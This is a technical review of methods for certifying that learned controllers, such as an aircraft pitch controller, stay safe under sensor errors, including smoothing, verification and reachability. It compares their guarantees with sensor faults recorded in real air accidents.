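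One version of the guarantee bounds the average score by how fast it can change as the errors grow. For the pitch controller with σ at 0.5, the formula subtracts up to 957 points per degree of total error, so a total error of 0.9 degrees would reduce the guaranteed score to zero for any starting score up to 600. Wu and colleagues call this bound loose and prefer one based on percentiles. For the same total error, the median score under attack is at least the score at the 3.5th percentile of noisy flights without sensor error. If 99.9% of those flights earn 600 points, the median stays at 600. The percentile bound is another form of the Policy Smoothing formula, so the adaptive lemma also covers it.

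Their tree search addresses the objection about unchecked states. It uses the policy that averages Q-values over many noisy copies. At each state, the search computes how large an error would have to be before the policy could choose the second-best command, then the third-best, and so on. It then simulates every command that is possible for a given ε and repeats the calculation in the resulting states until the end of the run. The lowest score on any branch is the guaranteed minimum score for that ε.

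The search requires a finite list of commands and an environment with no randomness, so any gusts must be fixed in advance. It can also become very large. If errors of size ε could switch the pitch controller between two commands at 20 of its readings, there are about a million possible flights, and at 100 readings there are about 10³⁰. Pruning and reusing earlier results shrink the search, but a controller that stays near a switching point would produce many readings where an error could change the command.

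In Freeway, the floor from the tree search exactly matched the score under attack over a wide range of error sizes, so the floor could not have been higher at those sizes. In Pong, the search gave a floor above zero only for small errors and little noise. Some training methods scored the same under attack but had very different certified floors, a difference that an attack test alone would have missed.

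### Distances between distributions

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) replaces the score-by-score calculation with a single optimisation. Sensor errors of limited size can change the distribution of noisy flights only by a limited amount, which the method measures with an f-divergence, a type of distance between probability distributions. It then finds the lowest average score among all distributions within that distance. Some of these distributions could not result from any sensor error, so the floor is lower than necessary but still valid. A standard duality argument reduces the search to choosing two numbers, which requires only the scores of sampled runs. Mu and colleagues used 1,000 runs to choose the numbers and 10,000 more to compute the floor with 99% confidence.

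The newer method's reported floors are higher than Policy Smoothing's at large budgets, most clearly in Freeway, but the advantage shrinks as σ grows. In CartPole, the calculation took 0.016 seconds per budget instead of 0.039. The earlier bound is already the best possible when the distribution of scores is known exactly, so the improvement must come from how the newer method handles a finite sample. For a yes-or-no property, there is probably little left to gain.

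The method also extends to other norms, including L1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute errors. Another version covers an attacker who can replace a limited number of commands. It protects the policy by making it choose its worst command with some fixed probability. That may be tolerable in CartPole, but it is hard to imagine in a controller for an aircraft's elevator.

### Giving bad flights more weight

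Li and colleagues use the same optimisation to certify a risk-sensitive score. If X is the total reward of a run, they replace its average with

(1/β) ln E[exp(βX)], with β below zero.

For small β, the measure is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance. How much the variance lowers it depends on the units of the reward. Suppose β is −0.6 and a controller earns the maximum reward in 99% of flights and nothing in the other 1%. If the maximum is 1, the measure is 0.986, just below the average of 0.99. If the maximum is 600, the measure is about 8, while the average is 594. Li and colleagues rescale their rewards to avoid numerical problems, which is sensible, but anyone quoting such a certificate in a safety case would have to justify the scale as well as β.

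Their derivation assumes that the sensor error occurs only at the first step. This is harmless for an L2 budget, because Kumar and colleagues proved that it is the worst case. It is also harmless for L1, because the L2 norm of a list never exceeds its L1 norm. However, the framework is presented as covering every finite p-norm, and the assumption fails when p is greater than 2. In the L4 norm (the fourth root of the summed fourth powers), 600 errors of 0.1 degrees are as large as a single error of 0.49 degrees. In the L2 norm, they are five times as large as that single error, and an analysis of the first step alone misses them. The experiments use only L1 and L2, so this gap doesn't affect them.

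Li and colleagues tested a simulated lunar lander, CartPole, and a problem in which a worn machine needs repair before it fails. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified floors than policies trained on the plain average, even when the certificate was for the plain average. The benefit grew as the β used in training moved from −0.3 to −0.7, then shrank at −0.8.

The repair problem suggests why. Early maintenance costs 2 and maintenance after failure costs 5, so a risk-averse policy repairs sooner. It repairs a machine well past the repair threshold even if the sensor makes the machine look healthier than it is. A pitch controller that lowers the nose at 11 degrees instead of 13 would gain the same kind of margin. With too much risk aversion, the policy repairs machines that don't need it and its score drops.

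The results at the largest budgets deserve less weight. In the lunar lander, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1, or 20σ. At 20σ, the Policy Smoothing bound reduces even a 99.99% success rate to practically zero, so it is unclear what a difference between two policies would mean at that budget.

### Smoothing with a filter on the commands

A controller may also have to reject commands that break a limit, and Khilji and colleagues show that this filtering can invalidate a smoothing certificate. Suppose the pitch controller makes 1,000 noisy copies of a reading, the filter rejects 900 of the resulting commands, and 90 of the remaining 100 are nose up. Putting 90% into the single-decision formula gives a radius of 0.64 degrees. But the proof requires the probability that a copy produces a nose-up command that passes the filter, because the share of commands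 that pass can change with the reading. That probability is 9%, and if the other ten accepted commands are all hold, the valid radius is 0.25 degrees.

The correction is to count the rejected copies in the total, which takes no extra computation. The usual formula stays valid without it if the noisy values that pass form a convex set, such as one unbroken range. The formula isn't guaranteed to hold for two separate ranges, such as those for passing a pillar on the left or the right. Omitting the correction can also produce false guarantees in practice. In a released image classifier that keeps only confident votes, the uncorrected formula certified 60% of test images at a radius of 0.5, and the corrected one certified 32%. Khilji and colleagues found a change of label inside the claimed radius for 12 of 128 images chosen in advance.

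An appendix extends the idea to whole runs. At each step:

1. The controller computes a preferred command and draws N noisy versions of it, called proposals.
2. A safety check examines the proposals in order, and the controller issues the first that passes.
3. If none passes, the controller goes through a fixed list of fallback commands.
4. If those fail too, it abstains and the run stops.

The perturbation here is a shift Δₜ in the preferred command. All N proposals share this shift, so together they carry more of its effect than one would. The factor κ measures how much more:

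κ = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the noise on different proposals. With four independent proposals κ is 4, because their average reveals the shift as clearly as one proposal with half the noise. As ρ approaches 1 the proposals become nearly identical, and κ approaches 1. If σ and κ stay constant during the run, the certified budget is

B = (σ/√κ)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where p is a lower confidence bound on the success rate without shifts and q is the rate required with them. With N = 1 this is the Policy Smoothing budget, applied to commands instead of readings. Four independent proposals would halve it.

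Khilji and colleagues tested three learned controllers on SafetyPointGoal2, a simulated robot that drives towards a goal among hazards. A run counted as safe if the robot incurred no safety cost before reaching the goal or completing 500 steps. The required rate was 50%. With four proposals, they set ρ so that κ was 1.05.

| Controller | Proposals | Safe runs out of 256 | Safe runs that reached the goal | Guaranteed rate, no shift | Guaranteed rate, B = 0.02 | Largest B for a 50% rate |
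|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 211 | 78 | 69.4% | 65.7% | 0.099 |
| 1 | 4 | 210 | 85 | 69.0% | 65.3% | 0.097 |
| 2 | 1 | 187 | 60 | 60.0% | 56.0% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 4 | 189 | 59 | 60.8% | 56.8% | 0.054 |
| 3 | 1 | 205 | 107 | 67.0% | 63.3% | 0.086 |
| 3 | 4 | 207 | 106 | 67.8% | 64.1% | 0.090 |

These guarantees are modest. A budget of 0.02, spread evenly over 500 steps, allows a shift of about 0.0009 per step, which is less than half a percent of σ. The guaranteed rate is below the measured rate (82% for the first controller) mostly because there were only 256 runs. Four highly correlated proposals did no better than one. Most safe runs timed out, so a robot that stayed still would also have done well. An earlier study, which required the robot to reach the goal before incurring any cost, did not certify a 50% rate.

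The theorem records abstention as an outcome and leaves the designer to decide whether it counts as success or failure. In this framework, the system takes no physical action after abstaining, but an aircraft keeps moving even without a command. A flight certificate would therefore have to count abstention as a failure or guarantee that some fallback always passes the check. The theorem does not prove that a permissible command exists at every step.

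Khilji and colleagues also state that their result does not cover errors in observations. Converting a command budget into a sensor budget would require a proven limit on how far the preferred command moves when a reading changes. Even that limit would not be enough if the safety check reads the same faulty sensor, because their theorem assumes that the perturbation affects the check only through the proposed commands. The Policy Smoothing theorem would again cover the whole system if the noise were added to the reading itself and both the policy and the check used that noisy reading.

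The paper states that its result does not prove forward invariance either. A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it can never leave. Proving this for the pitch controller would require finding a set of angles, speeds and rotation rates, all clear of the stall, that the aircraft stays in under every permitted error. A trajectory certificate instead bounds the probability of one event over a fixed period. A flight would therefore count as safe even if the aircraft finished its 30 certified seconds at 14.9 degrees with the nose still rising.

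## What can deterministic verification prove instead?

Deterministic verification uses the network's weights to calculate what the network can output for every reading in a given range, instead of running it on noisy samples and counting the outputs. The result has no confidence level, and it applies to the base policy as trained, so the aircraft needs no added noise in flight. The weights are enough to verify a single decision, but verifying a whole flight also requires a model of the aircraft's physics.

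### Passing bounds through a network

Most of the networks in this section are built from ReLU neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum a of its inputs, then outputs ReLU(a), which is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a very small network decides between nose up and hold. From the reading y it computes h₁ = ReLU(11 − y) and h₂ = ReLU(9 − y). Its preference for nose up is

m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5,

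and it commands nose up whenever m is positive. The sensor reads 9 degrees, which gives m = 1.5, but it may be wrong by up to 1 degree. The network would give the same command at the true angle if m is positive for every y from 8 to 10.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity:

- 11 − y lies between 1 and 3, and so does h₁.
- 9 − y lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
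- m is therefore at least 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5.

This bound is negative, so the proof fails, even though the real minimum of m is 0.5. The bound is too low because the calculation combined the lowest h₁, which occurs at 10 degrees, with the highest h₂, which occurs at 8 degrees.

The method that Everett and colleagues use avoids this by keeping y in the calculation. A ReLU whose input is always positive passes it on unchanged, and one whose input is always negative outputs 0. If the input a can run from a negative value l to a positive value u, the neuron is undecided, and its output lies between two parallel lines, ua/(u − l) and u(a − l)/(u − l). For h₂ these lines are ½(9 − y) and ½(10 − y). Putting the upper line in place of h₂ gives

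m ≥ (11 − y) − ½(10 − y) − 0.5 = 5.5 − ½y,

which is at least 0.5 for every y up to 10. This proves that the command cannot change. If we widen the range until each proof fails, interval arithmetic certifies an error of 0.75 degrees and the linear bounds certify 1.5 degrees. The network really does switch at 10.5 degrees, so here the second answer is exact. In general the lines leave some slack at every undecided neuron. Even in this example they put the maximum of m at 2.0, when it is 1.5.

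With several inputs, the lower bound is a weighted sum of the readings plus a constant. Its minimum over a box of errors is its value at the actual readings minus the sum, over all channels, of each weight's absolute value times that channel's error limit. Similar formulas cover errors bounded in the L2 norm and other norms. The calculation is fast; an earlier version cited by Everett and colleagues checked a handwritten-digit image in under 200 milliseconds, with a run time that grows in proportion to the size of the network.

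### Exact solving

An exact method removes the slack by considering both cases for each undecided neuron. In the example, h₂ is 9 − y for readings below 9 and 0 above, and m is a straight line within each case, so its minimum is easy to find. Twenty undecided neurons can require about a million cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth on the hardest instances.

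Reluplex was the first solver of its type designed for neural networks. It searches for an input that violates the property, splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. Finding such an input gives engineers a concrete failure to study, while showing that none exists proves the property.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The standard aviation test for these tools comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal part advises "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to either side, based on where the other aircraft is and how both are moving. The designers computed the value of each advisory in advance and stored the values in tables. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a horizontal table thinned by a factor of about 180 exceeds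 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small networks to imitate the tables.

The Reluplex paper checks early versions of these networks against ten avoidance properties. An avoidance property specifies a range of encounters and an advisory that the network must not give in them, such as "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead. To cover sensor error, the proof must hold over a wider range, because an intruder straight ahead may appear slightly to one side.

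Later work used reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state a system can reach. One such analysis checked that the networks preserve the pattern of advisories in the tables. Another proved that two simplified open-source systems, HCAS (horizontal) and VCAS (vertical), avoid collisions in the closed loop.

A verification tool is complete if, given enough time, it can always determine whether a property holds. Reluplex's running time grows exponentially with network size, so in practice Reluplex is limited to small regions of the input. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of several tools on air-to-air collision avoidance in which none was both complete and scalable, and each made a different tradeoff between coverage and running time.

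One practical approach is to use a fast tool first and an exact one for the cases the first cannot settle. An earlier study of the horizontal networks did this over 304,000 boxes of inputs. Where it could not confirm the network's answer for a box, it stored the table's answer instead. The study covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and a time of zero to the closest approach. HCAS also fixes both speeds, at 200 feet per second, while the full ACAS Xu specification covers 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues count about 54,000 grid points for HCAS and estimate 1.2 billion for the full system. A proof about HCAS is therefore evidence that the method works, but it gives little information about a network an airline or drone operator could install.

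### From one decision to the closed loop

Reachability analysis of a closed loop starts from a set of possible aircraft states and repeats three operations at each time step:

1. Widen the set by the permitted sensor error, to get every possible reading.
2. Bound the commands the network can give for those readings.
3. Apply the physics f to those states and commands, to get a set that contains every possible next state.

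If none of the resulting sets touches the unsafe set U, the flight is safe for every permitted sequence of errors. The sets are usually larger than they need to be, and since each one is the input to the next step, the excess can build up.

Suppose a pitch controller has a target of 9 degrees, and each command corrects half of the measured deviation. The aircraft starts within 1 degree of the target, and the sensor error is at most 0.2 degrees. If d is the true deviation and δ is the sensor error, the next deviation is d − ½(d + δ), or ½d − ½δ, so the aircraft closes in on its target. Interval arithmetic treats d and the command as unrelated, so it includes a case in which the pitch is already 1 degree too high and the controller raises it by another 0.6 degrees.

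| Step | Largest real deviation | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00° | 1.00° |
| 1 | 0.60° | 1.60° |
| 2 | 0.40° | 2.50° |
| 3 | 0.30° | 3.85° |
| 4 | 0.25° | 5.88° |
| 5 | 0.23° | 8.91° |

After a quarter of a second, the computed set includes angles above 15 degrees, so the analysis can no longer rule out a stall, even though one could never happen.

Linear bounds and star sets (regions described by a centre, a list of directions and limits on movement along them) describe the set better because they can record that the command depends on the state. For this controller they would give the middle column exactly. The bounds would be looser for a real network, because of its undecided neurons, and looser still with nonlinear physics. Engineers can also cut the starting set into smaller pieces and analyse each one, but the number of pieces multiplies with every additional state variable.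 This calculation also lets the sensor error change at every step, which is pessimistic if the error is a fixed unknown bias.

### Choosing the command with the best guaranteed value

Everett and colleagues use bound propagation to choose commands during operation. Their method, CARRL, takes a trained network that estimates a Q-value for each command. At every step it computes a lower bound on each Q-value over all the true states that could have produced the reading, and issues the command with the highest lower bound.

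Suppose the pitch controller reads 11 degrees and the sensor may be wrong by 3 degrees.

| Command | Q-value at the reading | Lowest Q-value from 8° to 14° |
|---|---|---|
| Nose up | 500 | 200 |
| Hold | 480 | 350 |
| Nose down | 460 | 440 |

The ordinary policy commands nose up, and CARRL commands nose down. CARRL also returns a certificate that bounds how much value its choice can lose. If no command's Q-value can exceed 560 anywhere in the range, nose down is at most 120 points worse than the best command for the true angle. These points are the network's estimates of future reward. The theory assumes that training made these estimates correct. If they are wrong, the certificate does not rule out a stall.

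In a cart-pole test with a network of two four-neuron layers, the ordinary policy scored the maximum of 200 with correct readings and 105 when an attacker shifted each reading by up to 0.075. CARRL, allowing for errors up to 0.1, scored 200 under the same attack. In the other main test, a simulated vehicle chose among 11 changes of heading to avoid a moving obstacle whose position it misread. Allowing for larger errors reduced collisions, but the reward fell sharply once the allowance exceeded about 0.2, and at 2.0 the vehicle moved away from the obstacle and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues attribute part of this to the cautious commands, which took the vehicle into situations unlike those in its training, where its Q-values were unreliable.

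The method needs little computation. A decision took 0.68 milliseconds for the cart-pole and 1.85 for the vehicle, compared with 0.24 and 0.30 for the ordinary network. Bounds that were tighter but slower to compute changed the chosen command less than 1% of the time when the allowed error was below 0.1. The researchers also tested Pong, where the network processes images, but they ran the network on every possible position of the ball instead of computing bounds, so that result is no evidence that the bounds are useful for a large image network.

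One suggested error limit for a sensor with Gaussian noise is two standard deviations, which includes 95% of readings. About 30 of the pitch controller's 600 readings would fall outside that limit, and the certificate doesn't cover the commands issued at those moments.

### Training a policy that is easier to certify

CAROL, described in Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri's *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, bounds the reward over many steps and works with continuous commands. It trains a policy together with a network that predicts the environment's next state. It uses abstract interpretation, a general technique for running a program on sets of values, to pass boxes of states through the policy and the learned model in turn. Training raises the ordinary reward and penalises the gap between that reward and the guaranteed minimum.

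The certificate contains a proof that anyone can check, in the form of a list of boxes, or ranges of possible values. In a small example from the paper, the state starts at 1, the command equals the reading, the next state is the sum of the state and the command, and each reading may be wrong by up to 0.5. The first command then lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the second state between 1.5 and 2.5, and the second command between 1 and 3. The reward is the sum of both states and both commands. Random disturbances average out to zero, so the average reward is at least 4, compared with 6 when the readings are correct.

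The researchers tested CAROL on four simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Its policies had higher certified rewards than policies from three other training methods. But the certificates cover very short periods. The certified reward was no longer good at 10 steps for Ant and at 20 steps for HalfCheetah. For the pitch controller, 20 steps is one second of flight. The certificates also covered only small errors, of 1/255 per observed value, although training had used errors of 0.05 to 0.075.

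At those larger errors, the evidence comes from tests under attack. On Ant, CAROL's average reward fell from 5,697 without an attack to 5,362 with one, while the same basic training method without the robustness penalty fell from 4,052 to 406. On Walker2d, another robust training method did better than CAROL under attack, with a reward of 4,444 compared with CAROL's 3,774.

The learned model weakens the guarantee further. Yang and colleagues estimated its error by comparing its predictions with the simulator under a set of random policies, and used an error limit that held 90% of the time. In their theorem, the probability that such a limit holds at all 10 steps can be as low as 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The theorem subtracts a correction for the cases where the limit fails, but the published figures leave it out. An aircraft manufacturer usually has a well-tested flight model and could avoid some of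 this loss, but would still have to justify that model's error limit.

### Searching for the smallest dangerous error

Another approach finds the smallest sensor error that could cause a collision. It searches backwards from the collision through the states and commands that could have led there. At each step, an exact verification tool finds the smallest error that would make the network give the required command. Each path is scored by the largest single error along it, and the search always extends the path with the lowest score. The first path to reach a safe starting state therefore gives the smallest maximum error that can produce that collision. Stopping early still gives a valid lower limit on that error. This method resembles the tree search of Wu and colleagues, but uses exact solving in place of smoothing.

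Researchers have run the search on four systems: the ACAS Xu networks, a task in which one aircraft rejoins another in formation, the cart-pole, and a simulated lunar lander. For the cart-pole and the lunar lander, they searched forwards from safe states over a limited number of steps.

- **ACAS Xu.** The smallest error that led to a collision was 0.63% of each variable's range. With errors in the bearing to the other aircraft alone, 1.4% was enough, or about 5 degrees. No sampled collision that began with one aircraft chasing the other's tail was possible with errors under 1%.
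- **Formation.** The smallest error was 7.1% of the range, just under 100 feet of position error.
- **Cart-pole.** In a set of cases where the search found a minimum of 1.6%, the best of three published attacks first succeeded at 1.65%, and succeeded every time only at 2.5%. The other two needed more than 13%.

With either of the two weaker cart-pole attacks, an engineer would have put the controller's tolerance at around eight times its real value.

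The dangerous errors were mostly persistent. On ACAS Xu and the formation task, most unsafe paths required wrong readings at more than three quarters of their steps, and no unsafe path on any system came from a single wrong reading.

The guarantee applies to one starting or final state at a time. The researchers sampled states to cover more of them, so 0.63% is the smallest error they found, and a smaller one may exist. The method also requires a finite list of commands and physics without randomness. For the formation task, they reduced rudder and throttle to four settings each. When they replayed the dangerous errors on the original controller with continuous commands, the aircraft came close but never collided.

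### A policy that can only choose certified controllers

All of these methods have to analyse the learned network. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues avoid this in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) by limiting what the network can do. They built a library of 81 conventional feedback controllers for a quadcopter. The learned policy selects one every tenth of a second, and the selected controller computes the commands.

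All 81 share a Lyapunov function, a single number V that measures how far the quadcopter is from its planned path. If z lists the errors in position, velocity, acceleration and so on, then V = zᵀPz for a fixed matrix P. Let Aᵢ describe how z changes over time under controller i. The certificate is a proof that

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q for every i,

where Q is a positive definite matrix. Every controller then reduces the same V whenever V is large compared with the sharpness of the planned path. If V starts below a certain limit it stays below it, in whatever order the policy switches between controllers. This is forward invariance, and it has no time limit. The function has to be shared because a controller that is stable on its own may reduce one measure of error while raising another's, and switching between two such controllers can make the errors grow.

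The proof assumes that the aircraft matches the model exactly, the motors never reach their limits, there is no delay, and the controllers receive the true z. A wrong reading that affected only the learned policy would do no harm, because any choice from the library is safe. But the selected controller also computes its commands from z, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in that input. The theorem defines "safe" as keeping the tracking errors within set bounds, and doesn't cover other physical limits.

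Tsai and colleagues tested behaviour outside these assumptions in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They compared the learned policy with a single fixed controller from the library and with a second learned policy. The second policy's 81 controllers were each stable, but the researchers could not find a shared function of this type for them. They trained each learned policy five times. A flight counted as safe if the quadcopter stayed within limits on altitude, tilt and distance and reached its target area within 3.66 seconds.

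| Condition | Fixed controller: safe / on time | Learned, shared certificate: safe / on time | Learned, no shared certificate: safe / on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Sensor noise | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 60 ms delay | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 2% / 81.5% |
| Wind, mismatch, noise and delay | 100% / 10% | 100% / 12.5% | 0% / 0% |

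The proof covers only the ideal row, and only the two policies that use the certified library. The sensor-noise row is weak evidence about the certificate because the policy without one did equally well and the paper does not give the size of the noise. The 60-millisecond delay produced a large difference, but the second library also contained a wider range of controller settings. Fast-reacting controllers generally tolerate less delay, so those settings may explain the failures better than the missing certificate does. None of the policies stayed safe with a 100-millisecond delay.

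The five trained versions of each policy flew the same 40 test scenarios. Forty independent flights without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 7%. Safety came from the library, while learning reduced the average hovering error in the ideal case from the fixed controller's 13.3 millimetres to 10.9.

### Compared with smoothing

| | Randomised smoothing | Bounds on one decision | Closed-loop proof |
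|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | A stated confidence, such as 99.9% | Certain for the network analysed | Certain if the plant model and its error limits are right |
| Network size | Any network that can run often enough | Bounds loosen in large networks; exact solving needs small ones | Small networks, or a library that makes the network irrelevant |
| Norm | Mainly L2, with one scale for all channels | Several norms, with a separate limit per channel | Usually a separate limit per channel at every step |
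| Plant model | None for one decision; flights to count for a whole run | None | Equations, or a learned model with an error limit |
| Time horizon | A whole flight, within a fixed total error | One step | Often short; unlimited with an invariant set |

The norm and the plant model matter most for a persistent fault. Policy Smoothing gave the pitch controller a budget of 0.9 degrees for a whole flight, or 0.037 degrees on every reading. The controller that removes half of each observed deviation can tolerate far more. If its sensor reads 5 degrees low on all 600 readings, the aircraft settles at 14 degrees and doesn't stall. A proof that uses the physics can establish this because it accounts for the fact that the aircraft stops moving away from its target. Smoothing treats the same fault as a total error of 122 degrees, so it gives no useful guarantee.

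Smoothing has the advantage when the network is large or the physics is hard to write down. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify classifiers of full-size photographs, while exact solvers have difficulty with the much smaller ACAS Xu networks. A pitch controller with a few dozen neurons and a good flight model is a good candidate for reachability analysis. A closed-loop proof for a controller that steers by camera would also need a model of how the image changes as the aircraft moves, which is much harder to supply than equations for pitch.

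## Do these bounds hold for the ways aircraft sensors really fail?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the size of the sensor error. Accident investigators have measured what faulty sensors sent to flight computers. The recorded errors in angle of attack reach tens of degrees, while the pitch controller's certified budget for a whole flight was 0.9 degrees. None of the aircraft in the four cases below used a learned controller, so the cases are evidence of how sensors fail, and we can only infer how a neural network would have responded.

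### What each fault looks like

Each kind of fault gives the perturbation δₜ a different pattern. In the table, h(xₜ) is again the reading of a perfect sensor.

| Fault | What the sensor delivers | Perturbation δₜ |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The truth plus a fixed amount b | b at every step |
| Drift | An error that grows slowly | rt, where r is the growth per step |
| Frozen value | The reading from step s, repeated | h(xₛ) − h(xₜ) |
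| Spike | A wrong value for a moment | Large for a few steps, zero otherwise |
| Dropout | Nothing, or a placeholder number | The placeholder minus the truth |
| Delay | The reading from k steps ago | h(xₜ₋ₖ) − h(xₜ) |

The errors from frozen and delayed readings depend on how the aircraft moves. If the pitch controller's readings arrive 0.1 seconds late, they are wrong by half a degree while the pitch angle changes at 5 degrees a second, and correct in steady flight. A sensor that freezes in steady flight also gives correct readings until the aircraft manoeuvres.

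One cause can produce any of these faults in several channels at once, so an engineer who treats the channels as independent will badly underestimate the chance that they fail together.

### Four recorded cases

**Lion Air 610.** On 28 October 2018, mechanics replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Boeing 737 MAX. The replacement had a bias of 21 degrees, which the installation test did not reveal. It read too high throughout the next flight and again the following morning on flight 610. On that flight, MCAS, a system designed to push the nose down at high angles of attack, activated repeatedly before the aircraft crashed into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

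The wrong angle also corrupted other measurements. Soon after take-off, the captain's airspeed reading was 9 knots lower than the first officer's, and his altitude reading was 230 feet lower. The US aviation authority, FAA (2022), listed the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue in its summary of the 737 MAX's return to service.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send false values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that the recorded angle of attack jumped from 2.1 degrees to 50.625 and back within three successive one-second samples. Many later spikes were also 50.625 degrees, and others were 16.875 or 5.625. The unit had probably put one measurement's label on another's value, and it marked most of the false air data as valid.

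The A330's computers filtered such errors by comparing the three angle-of-attack values. If the first or second was far from the median, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted one new sample without repeating the comparison. On this flight, a second spike was present at that moment. The computers averaged its 50.6 degrees with the other sensor's 2.3 and acted on an angle of about 26 degrees.

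Airbus's simulations reproduced the recorded elevator movement when the second spike continued for 0.4 seconds after the 1.2-second hold ended. The spike must have ended within a second, because the computers would otherwise have rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. But a limit on how fast the filtered value could change made the false angle fade gradually, so the computers kept the nose-down command active for about 1.8 seconds. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured.

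The ground speed that the same unit reported also drifted away from the true value until it reached 1,000 knots, where it stayed except for some lower spikes. At times the unit sent angle-of-attack data marked as invalid, which the flight recorder stored as −45 degrees. A policy that treated that placeholder as a real angle would have an input error of about 47 degrees.

**XL Airways Germany 888T** was a check flight of an Airbus A320 with seven people on board. The French investigation bureau, BEA, found that two of the three angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving in level flight at 32,000 feet and stayed stuck until the flight ended. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, both failed because workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors, and water that entered at least two of them later froze. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records that the aircraft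 returned to the airspace of its departure airport after about an hour. The crew, unaware of the frozen sensors, then did low-speed checks at a fairly low altitude and lost control, and all seven people died.

If two of three sensors freeze at similar values, they agree with each other, so comparing all three can make the working sensor look faulty. The ATSB describes this weakness in the A330 and A340, whose computers would reject the correct value and average the two wrong ones. Airbus knew this could happen but considered a simultaneous failure of two units extremely improbable. Flight 888T was an A320, which is a different type, so the ATSB's description shows how frozen sensors can cause a working one to be rejected but doesn't establish that this happened on that flight.

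On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes of Air France 447, an A330 flying over the Atlantic. BEA reports that the speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60 and stayed wrong for 29 seconds. The speed on the standby instrument fell moments later and took longer to recover. The recorder did not store the speed on the right display. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

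The airspeed readings failed again during the stall. When the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees, every recorded speed became invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot pushed the nose down, the angle decreased, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned. A test that adds errors on a fixed schedule would miss this kind of fault, because the pilots' commands partly determined when the readings failed.

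### The added noise is not a model of the fault

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the readings, and none of these faults was Gaussian. It is tempting to conclude that smoothing certificates can't apply to them, but this confuses two quantities. The policy receives

h(xₜ) + δₜ + wₜ,

where δₜ is the sensor error and wₜ is the noise that the controller's own computer adds. The proof requires wₜ to be Gaussian, which the designer can ensure because the computer generates it. For a single decision, the only requirement on δₜ is that it lies inside the certified ball, the set of all errors smaller than the radius. If the pitch controller's radius is 0.67 degrees, the certificate covers an offset of half a degree whether it comes from a bent vane, a frozen one or an attacker.

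The whole-flight certificate also requires each error to be settled before the computer draws the noise for that reading. Real sensor faults normally meet this condition. The error caused by ice on a probe, for example, can't depend on noise that hasn't been drawn yet. The condition could fail if data became corrupted inside the flight computer after it had added the noise.

In simulated testing of the kind GS and colleagues do, by contrast, the random errors really are a model of the fault.

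A smoothing certificate can therefore cover a bias or a frozen value, provided the error is small enough to fall inside the certified ball. The next step is to compare the size of the recorded faults with the size of that ball.

### Do the recorded errors fit inside the ball?

A constant bias b over 600 readings has an L2 norm of b√600, or 24.5b. The pitch controller's budget was 1.81σ, so the largest bias it covers is

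b = 1.81σ / √600 = 0.074σ,

which is 0.037 degrees when σ is 0.5. The Lion Air bias was more than 500 times as large. The allowance also shrinks with time. For a 12-minute flight with the same budget, it would be about 0.0075 degrees.

The bounds allow a larger error if it is a short spike. A spike lasting 0.4 seconds, which affects 8 readings, can be up to 0.32 degrees, while one lasting a full second can be up to 0.2 degrees. The spike that triggered the first Qantas pitch-down had an error of about 48 degrees.

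The table applies these errors to the 30-second example flight. The two quarter-degree errors are invented, for comparison.

| Error over the 600 readings | L2 norm | Multiple of the 0.9° budget | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of 0.037° | 0.9° | 1 | 0.037° |
| Drift from 0° to 0.25° | 3.5° | 4 | 0.25° |
| Bias of 0.25° | 6.1° | 7 | 0.25° |
| Qantas spike, one reading | 48° | 53 | 48° |
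| Qantas spike, 0.4 seconds | 137° | 151 | 48° |
| Lion Air bias | 514° | 568 | 21° |

Adding more noise can't close this gap. To cover the Lion Air bias with the same guarantee, σ would have to be 284 degrees, and the controller would still have to complete 99.9% of its flights with that much noise on every reading. A policy could do that only if it hardly used the angle-of-attack sensor.

An L-infinity limit suits persistent errors much better, because it counts only the largest single error. For example, the simple controller removes half of each measured deviation from its 9-degree target, so its true deviation never exceeds the largest sensor error if it starts within that range. The angle therefore stays below 15 degrees for every sequence of errors smaller than 6 degrees, however long the flight lasts. That includes the permanent 5-degree bias from the earlier comparison with smoothing,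 which is 135 times what the L2 budget allows.

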